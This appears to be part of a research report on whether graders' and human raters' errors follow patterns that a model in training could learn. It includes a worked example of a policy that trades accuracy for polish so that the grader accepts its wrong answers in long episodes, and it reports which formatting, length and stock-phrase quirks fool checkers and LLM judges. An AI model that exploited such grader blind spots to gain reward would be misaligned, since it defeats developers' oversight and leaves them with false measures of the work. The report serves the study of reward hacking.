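Suppose a grader accepts right answers 95% of the time and unpolished wrong ones 10% of the time. It accepts polished wrong answers 10% of the time in short episodes but 60% of the time in long ones, perhaps because it stops checking details. The policy can work honestly or put part of its effort into polish. Honest work produces a right answer in 90% of short episodes and 50% of long ones. Polishing lowers those rates to 70% and 20%.

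In long episodes, honest work earns 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525, while polishing earns 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. In short episodes, honest work earns 0.865 and polishing earns 0.695. When three quarters of the episodes are short, the totals are as follows.

| Strategy | Observed reward | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| Always polishing | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Polishing only in long episodes | 0.816 | 0.725 |

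A policy that couldn't detect the length would get the most reward by staying honest. If it recognised the length correctly less than about 78% of the time, it would lose more reward by polishing short answers than it gained on long ones. If more than about 54% of the episodes were long, however, polishing would increase its reward even without detection.

Right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones in every part of this example. Even among polished answers in long episodes, the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.35. A positive J everywhere protects the intended behaviour if the policy can't influence the feature and correct work takes no extra effort. A positive J doesn't protect that behaviour here, because the policy can give up some accuracy to make the grader more likely to accept its mistakes.

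An audit of the policy's graded work before the change would have found 10% false positives and 5% false negatives for both short and long answers, just as if the errors were random, because an honest policy doesn't produce polished wrong answers. More data of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident that the errors were random. Once the policy has learned to polish its long answers, the grader accepts about 46% of all its wrong answers.

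Real audits may have this blind spot. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, whereas a grader used in training sees answers that keep changing. They cite one grader, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Because that comparison is between models and not over the course of training, they present it only as a hypothesis that audits understate exploitable errors.

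### Error rate and direction

The *rate* of an error is how often it occurs, and its *direction* is which behaviour it favours. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one grader accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct one. Another accepted numbers only on one side of it, either above or below, so it accepted half as wide a range of wrong answers. This one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start, but models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors consistently push a model towards overestimating or underestimating.

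A very high error rate can also do little lasting harm. One grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual, but with a delay. The model could switch languages and still get the sum right.

Some errors that would be easy to describe to a developer were hard for a model to use. For example, one grader accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set interval. In most runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and the error only slowed training. Models used the error more when the interval was wide or close to the length their answers already tended towards.

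Another grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". This trigger wrecked training when it always worked, but when it worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Expected reward explains part of this. A wrong answer with the trigger earned about 0.5 on average, while a model that had learned the task could earn about 0.9 by solving it. At the start, however, the models solved only about a fifth of the problems, so using the trigger would have earned them more. Whether a policy exploits an error that would raise its reward therefore also depends on what it happens to try and how quickly it learns the task.

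### Frozen noise

Random errors can become predictable when the developer reuses them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong for unforeseeable reasons. When the policy first gets a task, it can't tell whether the key is wrong. But if training goes through the tasks ten times, the same 100 keys are wrong every time, so the policy can memorise the errors. The task's identity is then the feature $z$, with an error rate of 100% for some tasks and 0% for the rest. The policy needs no record of earlier episodes, because earlier updates have changed its weights.

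Baygorrea and Gomes measured this kind of memorisation in their digit networks. Let $Y$ be the true digit, $\tilde Y$ the noisy label and $\hat Y$ the network's prediction. Their measure is

$$\frac{I(\hat Y; \tilde Y \mid Y)}{H(\tilde Y \mid Y)}$$

Knowing the true digit still leaves some uncertainty about the noisy label, and the measure is the fraction of that uncertainty that the prediction removes. The measure rose on the training images as the networks memorised the wrong labels, but it stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels. The networks had learned particular errors without becoming any better at predicting new ones.

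*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same fact to test for memorisation, since a network can match randomly assigned labels only by memorising them. In an experiment on photographs, 10% of which were wrongly labelled, penalising memorisation lowered the network's training accuracy on the wrongly labelled images, while accuracy on the others stayed high.

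In reinforcement learning, a policy can memorise a wrong label only if it sometimes gives that label as its answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the policy can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. Training reinforces the wrong answer when the label is active. With an inactive label, every answer fails, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Similarly, if a task's verdict is permanently reversed, a policy that always solves the task is always rejected, so it never finds out that a wrong answer would have passed.

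Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and found that active and inactive labels differed in effect mainly at high noise levels. The model's average score on six mathematics tests still rose from 24.8 to 36.2 with 90% inactive labels, but fell to 21.7 with 90% active labels. They created the active labels during training from the model's own wrong answers, so the comparison is better evidence about reachable errors than about strictly frozen ones.

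They also found that the harm from wrong labels took time to appear. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rose together at first, because what the model learned from the correct labels also helped it solve the wrongly labelled problems. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that experiments with random flips misrepresent ordinary training, in which a program compares answers with a fixed key. They collected 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the model on them for three passes. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points below a model trained on correct keys and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop in which the model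 earns reward for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and they stopped training after two passes. If such keys merely gave the model nothing to learn, they should have wasted training without doing this much harm. One possible explanation is that small whole numbers are common answers, so the model sometimes matched the key by accident and training reinforced the faulty reasoning behind the match. Zhu and Kang did not test whether the model had memorised individual keys, so their results show that fixed wrong labels are harmful but not how much of the harm comes from memorisation.

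Correcting for the average error rate does not solve this problem. It treats every task as slightly unreliable, but each key is either always wrong or always right. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with 50% wrong keys, algorithms designed to handle noise, including one that corrects rewards for known error rates, did about as well as the standard method and at least 3 points worse than training on clean data.

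Egashira and colleagues found that random errors mostly delay learning, but their experiments do not cover this situation. Their models went through the data only once, so no error recurred.

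## Do the errors of human raters and automatic graders follow detectable patterns?

The errors of human raters and automatic graders usually follow detectable patterns. The hypothetical graders in the previous section erred more in long episodes or on one topic, and real graders' errors also depend on features like these. Some features affect errors more strongly than others, and the policy can observe some better than others. A policy reads the task and writes the answer, so it has access to difficulty, topic and format. It usually can't determine who will grade its work or whether that person is tired.

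Many studies measure error against the majority view of a group of people, so some of the "errors" they count are reasonable minority readings. Other studies check only whether raters contradict themselves, which shows that a rater is unreliable but not which of the conflicting ratings was wrong.

### Three sources of human labelling error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a human label into three parts. If annotator $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, the error is

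$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise, such as a lapse of attention. They applied the split to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Two months later the same people reviewed the pooled labels, along with the written explanations for them.

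The analysis estimates how much the odds of a label departing from the consensus vary with each source. The standard deviations, in log-odds, were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. The typical error rate was about 18%.

| Source | Error rate, one standard deviation below typical | Error rate, one standard deviation above typical |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 9.5% | 31.6% |
| Annotator | 14.0% | 22.9% |
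| Occasion | 15.0% | 21.5% |

The item mattered most. The figures for annotators and rounds are much less certain than the figure for items, because there were only four annotators and two rounds of judgement.

This ranking also depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it, errors varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They also analysed how often each person accepted labels during the review, which is closer to what a reward rater does. Acceptance varied about as much with the person judging (1.08) as with the item (0.97), and very little with the person who had written the label (0.13). When people grade others' work, the grader's strictness may therefore matter as much as the item's difficulty.

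### Difficulty

In the consensus analysis, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. This figure overstates how well errors could have been predicted in advance, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. The disagreement that marks an item as ambiguous also produces the departures from consensus that count as errors.

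An older study of image labels has a firmer standard of correctness, because each image already had an official label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Three workers labelled each image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers had erred independently at their individual rates, all three would have been right on 55.8% of the images. The published rates imply that all three were right on 59.8%, and that all three chose the same wrong class on roughly 240 images.

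Errors could cluster like this just because some classes are easy to confuse. To check, Wei and colleagues divided each class's images into five similar-looking groups. The workers' mistakes differed between groups within a class, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that errors depended on the class alone (p-value about $10^{-36}$). The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it is probably too small because the test counted ten altered versions of the same images.

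A comparison set of artificial labels had the same confusion rates between classes as the human labels but did not depend on anything else about the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard network trained on the artificial labels scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher than one trained on the human labels. The human errors therefore had structure that the class-level rates did not capture, and that structure lowered the network's score further.

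Some of the labels counted as mistakes were arguably correct. In a companion dataset with 100 classes, workers tended to label a picture of a man holding a flatfish as "man", but the official label was "flatfish".

Difficulty has a stronger effect on automatic graders that lack an answer key. The grader described earlier was about 80 times as likely to reject a correct answer in the hardest quarter of problems as in the easiest. Such a grader has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, so it would be expected to make more errors on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison in which general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of grading accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

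The policy can roughly estimate how difficult a task is from the task itself and its own uncertainty. But tasks that are hard for the policy aren't necessarily hard for the grader, especially if the grader is a person or a program with an answer key.

### Errors that graders share

If two graders' errors are random and independent, the graders make the same mistake only by coincidence. If they share mistakes more often than chance would predict, something about the tasks or answers is misleading both of them. The overlap can therefore reveal a pattern even when nobody knows which feature causes it.

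Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and the human majority counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

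$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With $k = 9$ judges, this gives an effective number of 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48.

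Shared difficulty explained little of the shortfall in accuracy. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulated judges that erred independently within each level. This accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to how hard a pair is for language models, so difficulty that it doesn't capture could explain some of the rest.

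Part of the pattern is that the models labeled pairs as contradictions when they were not. This mistake made up 51% of the confusions in the cases where all nine models were wrong, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports less overlap in the errors of ten open-weight judges (models that anyone can download). Their average error correlation was 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In a related comparison, different models had an average error correlation of 0.24, while two judges that differed only in the random seed used in their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. That is modest for near-identical judges, and it suggests that many of a judge's errors depend on accidents of its own training. A policy could hardly anticipate such errors without experience of that judge.

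Errors also recur when one checker grades several answers to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with eight attempts per problem, in which the intraclass correlation of the checker's failures was 0.53. Slightly more than half of the variation in failures was therefore between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. By the formula above, eight verdicts with that correlation provide about as much information about the checker's failure rate as 1.7 independent ones.

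Gupta and Joshi caution that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. If the checker is worse at recognising right answers to hard problems, a policy that can judge difficulty can predict the errors. But difficulty could also produce the correlation without any pattern in how the checker errs. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. Over eight attempts, it will make 0.8 errors on average on a problem the policy always solves and none on a problem the policy never solves. Its errors then cluster by problem even though they are random given the true reward.

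Faulty unit tests are also concentrated in certain problems. In one set of Python problems that Gupta and Joshi describe, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. A developer who has the tests can find those suites. The policy gets the problem statement but usually not the tests, so it may be unable to identify which problems have weak tests.

A policy can see the sentence pairs that fooled all nine of Kohli's models, so it could in principle learn to recognise them. But a policy that is a language model may make the same mistake as the judge. It would then earn reward for an unintentional error, without predicting the judge's.

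### Topic

The error rates of automatic graders can depend strongly on topic, which is the easiest feature for a policy to detect because the task states it. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Scientific answers can take more forms than a fixed rule allows for, so the checkers reject correct answers more often.

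Both the rate and the direction of grading errors can change with the topic. Another study in the survey compared the verdicts of a weak judging model, which scored answers against checklists, with those of a panel of stronger models. The weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of cases in medicine and 19.8% in science, but wrongly withheld it in 6.8% of cases in medicine and 4.4% in science. It was therefore more lenient in science, which a policy might exploit if it could tell the two subjects apart.

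For human raters, the best evidence concerns consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated on a 100-point scale how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

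The ratio divides the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from an equal number of that annotator's ratings picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates the theme consistently, and a ratio near 1 means that ratings within the theme vary about as much as a random selection.

Most annotators had ratios below 1. The variance of the ratio was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between annotators, with 0.026 unexplained. Theme accounted for about half of the variation, and annotator for about a ninth.

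This is weaker evidence of topic-dependent error than it may seem, because requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and the ratio counts the resulting differences in ratings as inconsistency. A theme that mixes mild and dangerous requests will score high for every annotator, even if all the ratings are right.

### Who is grading

Ghafouri and colleagues studied 97 of the PluriHarms annotators and found that age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistently they rated. Small effects remain possible, but none was large enough to help a developer screen out unreliable raters in advance.

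The more inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more inconsistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If these ratings became rewards for refusing harmful requests, the inconsistent raters would therefore tend to push the reward in one direction rather than only adding random variation.

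Researchers in educational testing have studied such differences for decades. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their models to data that OpenAI collected while training a summarising model on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The model assumes that

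$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the summary, $\delta_i$ is the strictness of the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the severity of the rater, and $\tau_{jk}$ describes how readily that rater moves from one score to the next. The spacing of a rater's $\tau$ values reflects any tendency to avoid extreme scores.

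Most of the fifteen raters had a severity close to zero. Three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, one of whom also favored the middle of the rating scale. Agreement between raters on the same summary was weak to moderate, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The adjustment changed the ranking of the summarization systems. By raw averages, T5, a model not trained on human feedback, ranked first. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

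A rater's estimated severity also varied with the system that had written the summary. If this variation is real, a policy could make some raters more lenient by writing in a certain way. But many of these estimates come from few ratings, so much of the variation may be chance. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large pools of well-trained raters in educational testing show few big effects of this kind. They suspect that the smaller and less experienced groups who label data for AI developers are more prone to them.

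As with the careless rater described earlier, stable differences in severity look random to a policy that can't tell who will grade it. They look less random when raters are assigned according to something the policy can observe. For example, if only two people on a project read Finnish, one of them will grade any task in Finnish.

With an automatic grader, the policy doesn't need to see the grader's identity, because the same grader usually scores every episode and its quirks are then constant throughout training. These quirks can differ sharply between graders, even within a single piece of software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, compared four programs that check mathematical answers. Two of them were configurations of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of a large set of correct answers.

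### Time and fatigue

The studies above provide little evidence of how strongly fatigue, a popular explanation for human error, affects raters. Chew and colleagues give fatigue as an example of situational noise and list order effects among the known problems in annotation, citing a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues. Their statistical model includes neither fatigue nor order effects. Their estimate for occasions (0.22) combines the effects of everything that changed between the two rounds, including the switch from writing labels to reviewing them.

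Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also name fatigue as a cause of inconsistent ratings but do not measure it. They estimate only the overall share of suspect ratings in five common datasets, which ranges from 1.44% to 47.77%. These are ratings that software flagged as doubtful, not confirmed errors.

The same person can give different answers to the same question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

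Ghafouri and colleagues attributed most of these cases to causes other than fatigue, though fatigue might explain some. They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to report, and that in 14 the person had made up a view on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. They classified the cases by reading the exchanges and had no record of how tired the raters were. They also selected cases with large differences, so the 44 don't show how often people change their minds.

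Even if fatigue strongly affected a human rater's scores, the policy usually couldn't detect it. The rater often reads an answer hours or days after the policy generated it, and the episode contains no information about how many answers the rater has already read.

Errors caused by fatigue could still correlate with features that the policy does see. Tired raters may skim long answers but read short ones properly, so length would predict some of their errors. Or raters may work through a dataset in a fixed order, with all the chemistry questions at the end, so topic would predict some of the errors. Both are plausible, but none of the studies above tested them.

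### Format, wording and length

A policy has the most control over the form of its answer, and some automatic checkers depend heavily on that form. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any checker that rejected one of these rewrites was wrong, so the audit needed no human judges. It produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers altered to be wrong.

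The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites that they were supposed to handle. Their failures were concentrated in a few kinds of rewrite. Changes to whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in one library's default configuration, which rejected 37.2% of correct answers with such changes but none with an unreduced fraction. The audit doesn't show how often these failures happen in training, because real models don't produce all these variants equally often.

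One checker also accepted wrong answers according to an exact rule. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers it judged, but the rule can't be inferred from that average. A policy has access to the approximate size of its own answer, so it has the information needed to predict when the checker will accept an off-by-one answer.

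The same sensitivity appears with answers that models actually wrote. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation.

Language models used as graders make the opposite mistake and accept answers that merely look right. In another study in the survey, researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as the answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These are older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the differences show that this weakness depends heavily on which model does the grading.

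Wording can sway human raters too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of PluriHarms requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rephrased version. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because there were only three pairs of requests and one researcher decided that they were equivalent.

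There is less evidence that human error depends on length. In the consensus analysis by Chew and colleagues, neither average sentence length nor word overlap between the two sentences had a detectable effect on human error. An increase of one standard deviation in sentence length multiplied the odds of error by 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.06). The texts were short, so the result may not carry over to raters who check several pages of reasoning or code.

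Automatic grading can depend on length by design. Developers usually limit answer length, and many training programs score an answer as wrong if it is cut off at the limit. Gupta and Joshi note that this penalty acts as reward noise, since some of the cut-off answers were on their way to a correct result. A policy can easily predict these errors because they occur only in answers that reach the limit.

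## Can capable models predict which labels are wrong?

Patterns in graders' errors matter only if a model can learn them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about advanced AI, argues that a capable model will. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses this item.

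Yudkowsky argues that if raters err in regular ways, the most accurate account of their ratings includes the errors. A model that learns to predict ratings perfectly therefore learns what raters reward, which differs from what they want. If it then searches for whatever would get the highest rating, it will tend to find cases that raters overrate. He thinks a different learning method would not help, because the errors come from the raters.

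That argument is about perfect learning. Real models learn from limited data and start with a lot of knowledge from earlier training. They might learn the intended task long before they learn the raters' mistakes, or they might learn both together.

### What the label-noise experiments tested

Sceptics of Yudkowsky's claim point to experiments with image labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy when there were 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one when the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. Out of every 101 labels, the correct digit gets about 11 and each wrong digit gets about 10.

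The same experiments included biased noise, in which the wrong labels favoured a class that was easy to confuse with the right one. The correct label was again the most probable, except at the extreme setting, where one wrong label became equally probable. Accuracy was near 90% when the correct label was only slightly more probable than that wrong label, and fell to about 50% at the extreme setting.

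Commenters in an online debate drew opposite conclusions from this. Those who side with Yudkowsky say that a network learns how often each label occurs for each kind of image. If 20% of the images of a 1 carry the label 7, a well-trained network should give 7 a probability of about 20% for any image of a 1. The accuracy score counts only the network's top answer, so it stays high even though the network has learned the error. Once the wrong label is the most common one, the top answer should be wrong nearly every time. On this reading, Yudkowsky had that case in mind, and the experiments stopped just short of it.

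The sceptics reply that mislabelling a large minority of images in one particular way is already a regular error with a short description. If such errors were as dangerous as claimed, the damage should have grown as they became more common, but it was small for most of the range. They also found a flaw in the other side's explanation that only the top answer matters. If that were true, accuracy should have stayed flat until the wrong label was as common as the right one, but it started to fall earlier. One suggestion is that noisier labels require more data.

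The theorem by Menon and colleagues described earlier explains most of this. As long as every item's flip rate is below one half, the best predictor of the noisy labels is also the best predictor of the true ones. Both sides could accept that, so their remaining disagreement is about how often a rater's most probable verdict is wrong. Digit experiments can't settle this, because the experimenters chose the error rates. In the study of image labels by Wei and colleagues, the majority of three workers was wrong on 9% of images, but with so few workers, some of those majorities will have been wrong by chance even though the most probable label was right.

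### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

A more direct test is to let a strong model learn from a supervisor that makes mistakes of its own. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with language models up to the size of GPT-4. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling on what it could achieve. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

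$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It was usually only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, a task closer to the subject of this report.

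But the students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. A developer who has only the noisy labels can't find that peak directly.

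Surprisingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although Burns and colleagues had trained all of them to match the supervisor's labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Larger students also gave the wrong labels lower probabilities. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that more capable models are better at predicting errors.

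This evidence is limited in two ways. The training sets were fairly small, and Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation. They also warn that the strong models may never have learned anything that would help them imitate a small language model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail. A model trained on a large share of the internet has read many accounts of how people misjudge things, while accounts of a small network's mistakes are much rarer.

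### When the errors are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues took this worry seriously enough to construct cases in which imitation was easy. In the simplest one, they took the numbers that a mid-sized language model computes internally when it reads a science question, and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisor saw only the first part of each list of numbers and the student saw more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly. They compared three kinds of labels:

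| Labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own | Little improvement on the supervisor, and many of the same errors |
| Correct labels with random flips, equally accurate overall | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| The supervisor's, with random flips added | Accuracy close to that of the supervisor before the flips |

The third result is the most informative about reward noise. The labels mixed random and systematic errors, and the student averaged out the random ones and stayed at roughly the supervisor's level. A developer who looked at those labels would have seen a lot of noise, some of it truly random, but the random errors did not keep the student from learning the systematic ones. Burns and colleagues also added random noise to weak labels with full language models. The students matched the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but did not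 end up more accurate.

In another experiment they started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. In some sets they flipped labels at random, and in others they mislabeled the longest texts. With random flips, the students often kept improving throughout training. When length determined the errors, the students learned them much faster than they learned the errors of a real weak supervisor. So one can predict little about what a model will learn from label errors by knowing only the error rate.

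In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence that gave the weak model's label as somebody's opinion and asked the student for its own. The student could then predict the label by reading it from the prompt. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks, so the students had essentially become copies of their supervisor. This case is artificial, but a grader whose preferences are visible in the model's input would create a similar situation.

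All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the model is trained directly on the wrong label. In reinforcement learning, a policy can't learn an error that none of its own answers trigger, as with the "inactive" labels described earlier.

### Imitation or shared difficulty?

Two models can make the same mistake because one has copied the other or because the question is hard. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky used the published charts for the language tasks to estimate that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and that the student agreed with it in about 90% of those cases and about 70% of the rest. On these figures, the student was wrong about 34% of the time, contradicting a correct label in 6% of all cases and repeating an incorrect one in 28%. The commenter concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

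Another commenter objected that counting all 28 points as imitation assumes the student would otherwise have been right about every question its supervisor got wrong. Two models of similar size, trained separately on correct labels, would also get many of the same questions wrong without any copying. As the student gets larger, it makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it shares fewer with its supervisor. On this account, agreement with the supervisor's errors falls because the student becomes more competent, and the fall is little evidence of a change in its tendency to imitate.

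The objection holds for the 28 points. It applies less well to the PGR, because the ceiling model was tested on the same questions and would have had trouble with the same ones. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model scores 90%, and the student recovers a quarter of the gap, scoring 67.5%. Difficulty can explain the 10 points between the ceiling and a perfect score, but the 22.5 points between the student and the ceiling come from the labels. The student either copied their errors or failed to learn the task properly from poor examples.

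Other evidence from Burns and colleagues suggests that copying was a large part of it. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. The student had the same labels as before, so many of the questions it had been getting wrong can't have been too hard for it.

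Shared difficulty is not a plausible explanation in the cases with constructed errors. The longest texts had wrong labels because of their length, whether or not they were hard to judge.

### Predicting people's choices and slips

Human graders are less regular than small networks. A strict test of a model's ability to predict them is to compare its predictions with the same people's answers when they face a question a second time. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, asked 58 people to choose between safe and risky options, such as 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100. Each participant answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. They saw half of the first week's problems again in the second week and the other half in the third.

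People were not very consistent. The median Cohen's κ between a person's first and second answers was 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A standard model of risky choice had reached 0.43 and 0.51 on data from an earlier forecasting tournament. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that such models predict people's choices better than those people's previous choices do.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the two sets of figures come from different people. For the 58 participants themselves, the model's κ was 0.23, about the same as for the repeat choices. In a second experiment, 47 people learned the odds by trying out the options, and their repeat choices gave a κ of 0.40 and 0.32, well above the model's 0.23. Sifar and Srivastava suspect that the models were tuned too closely to the tournament data.

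Groups were easier to predict than individuals. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of the 58 participants who took the gamble on each problem. Asking the same people again gave similar correlations, 0.78 and 0.67. A policy usually has to forecast a group too. It seldom has information about who will grade its answer, so it needs to estimate the share of raters who would accept it.

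*Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?*, a 2026 research note, sets the harder test of predicting the exact mistake a particular person made. The data came from 53 people who tried to repeat short sequences of digits from memory. An earlier study, *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, had given language models a memory with only four slots and found that some of them then failed about as often as people do. The note tests whether they also fail in the same places.

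In the test data, people typed the wrong digit or stopped too early at 52 positions. A language model with a four-slot memory reproduced four of these errors. Typing random digits would have reproduced three, and a small decision-tree program trained on other trials, with no knowledge of language, reproduced seven. All three methods reproduced few of the errors, and the counts are too small to rank them.

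The test wasn't quite fair to the language model, which had to perform the memory task itself and happen to slip where the person had slipped. Nobody gave it examples of human errors or asked it to predict any. To match an error, it also had to produce the exact wrong digit out of ten, or give up at the exact point where the person did. A grader that can only accept or reject has one way to err on each answer, which makes its errors easier to guess. The note is better evidence that a model can match the human error rate without matching the individual errors. A developer who finds that a simulated rater is wrong as often as real raters shouldn't assume that it's wrong about the same answers.

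### The limit set by inconsistent raters

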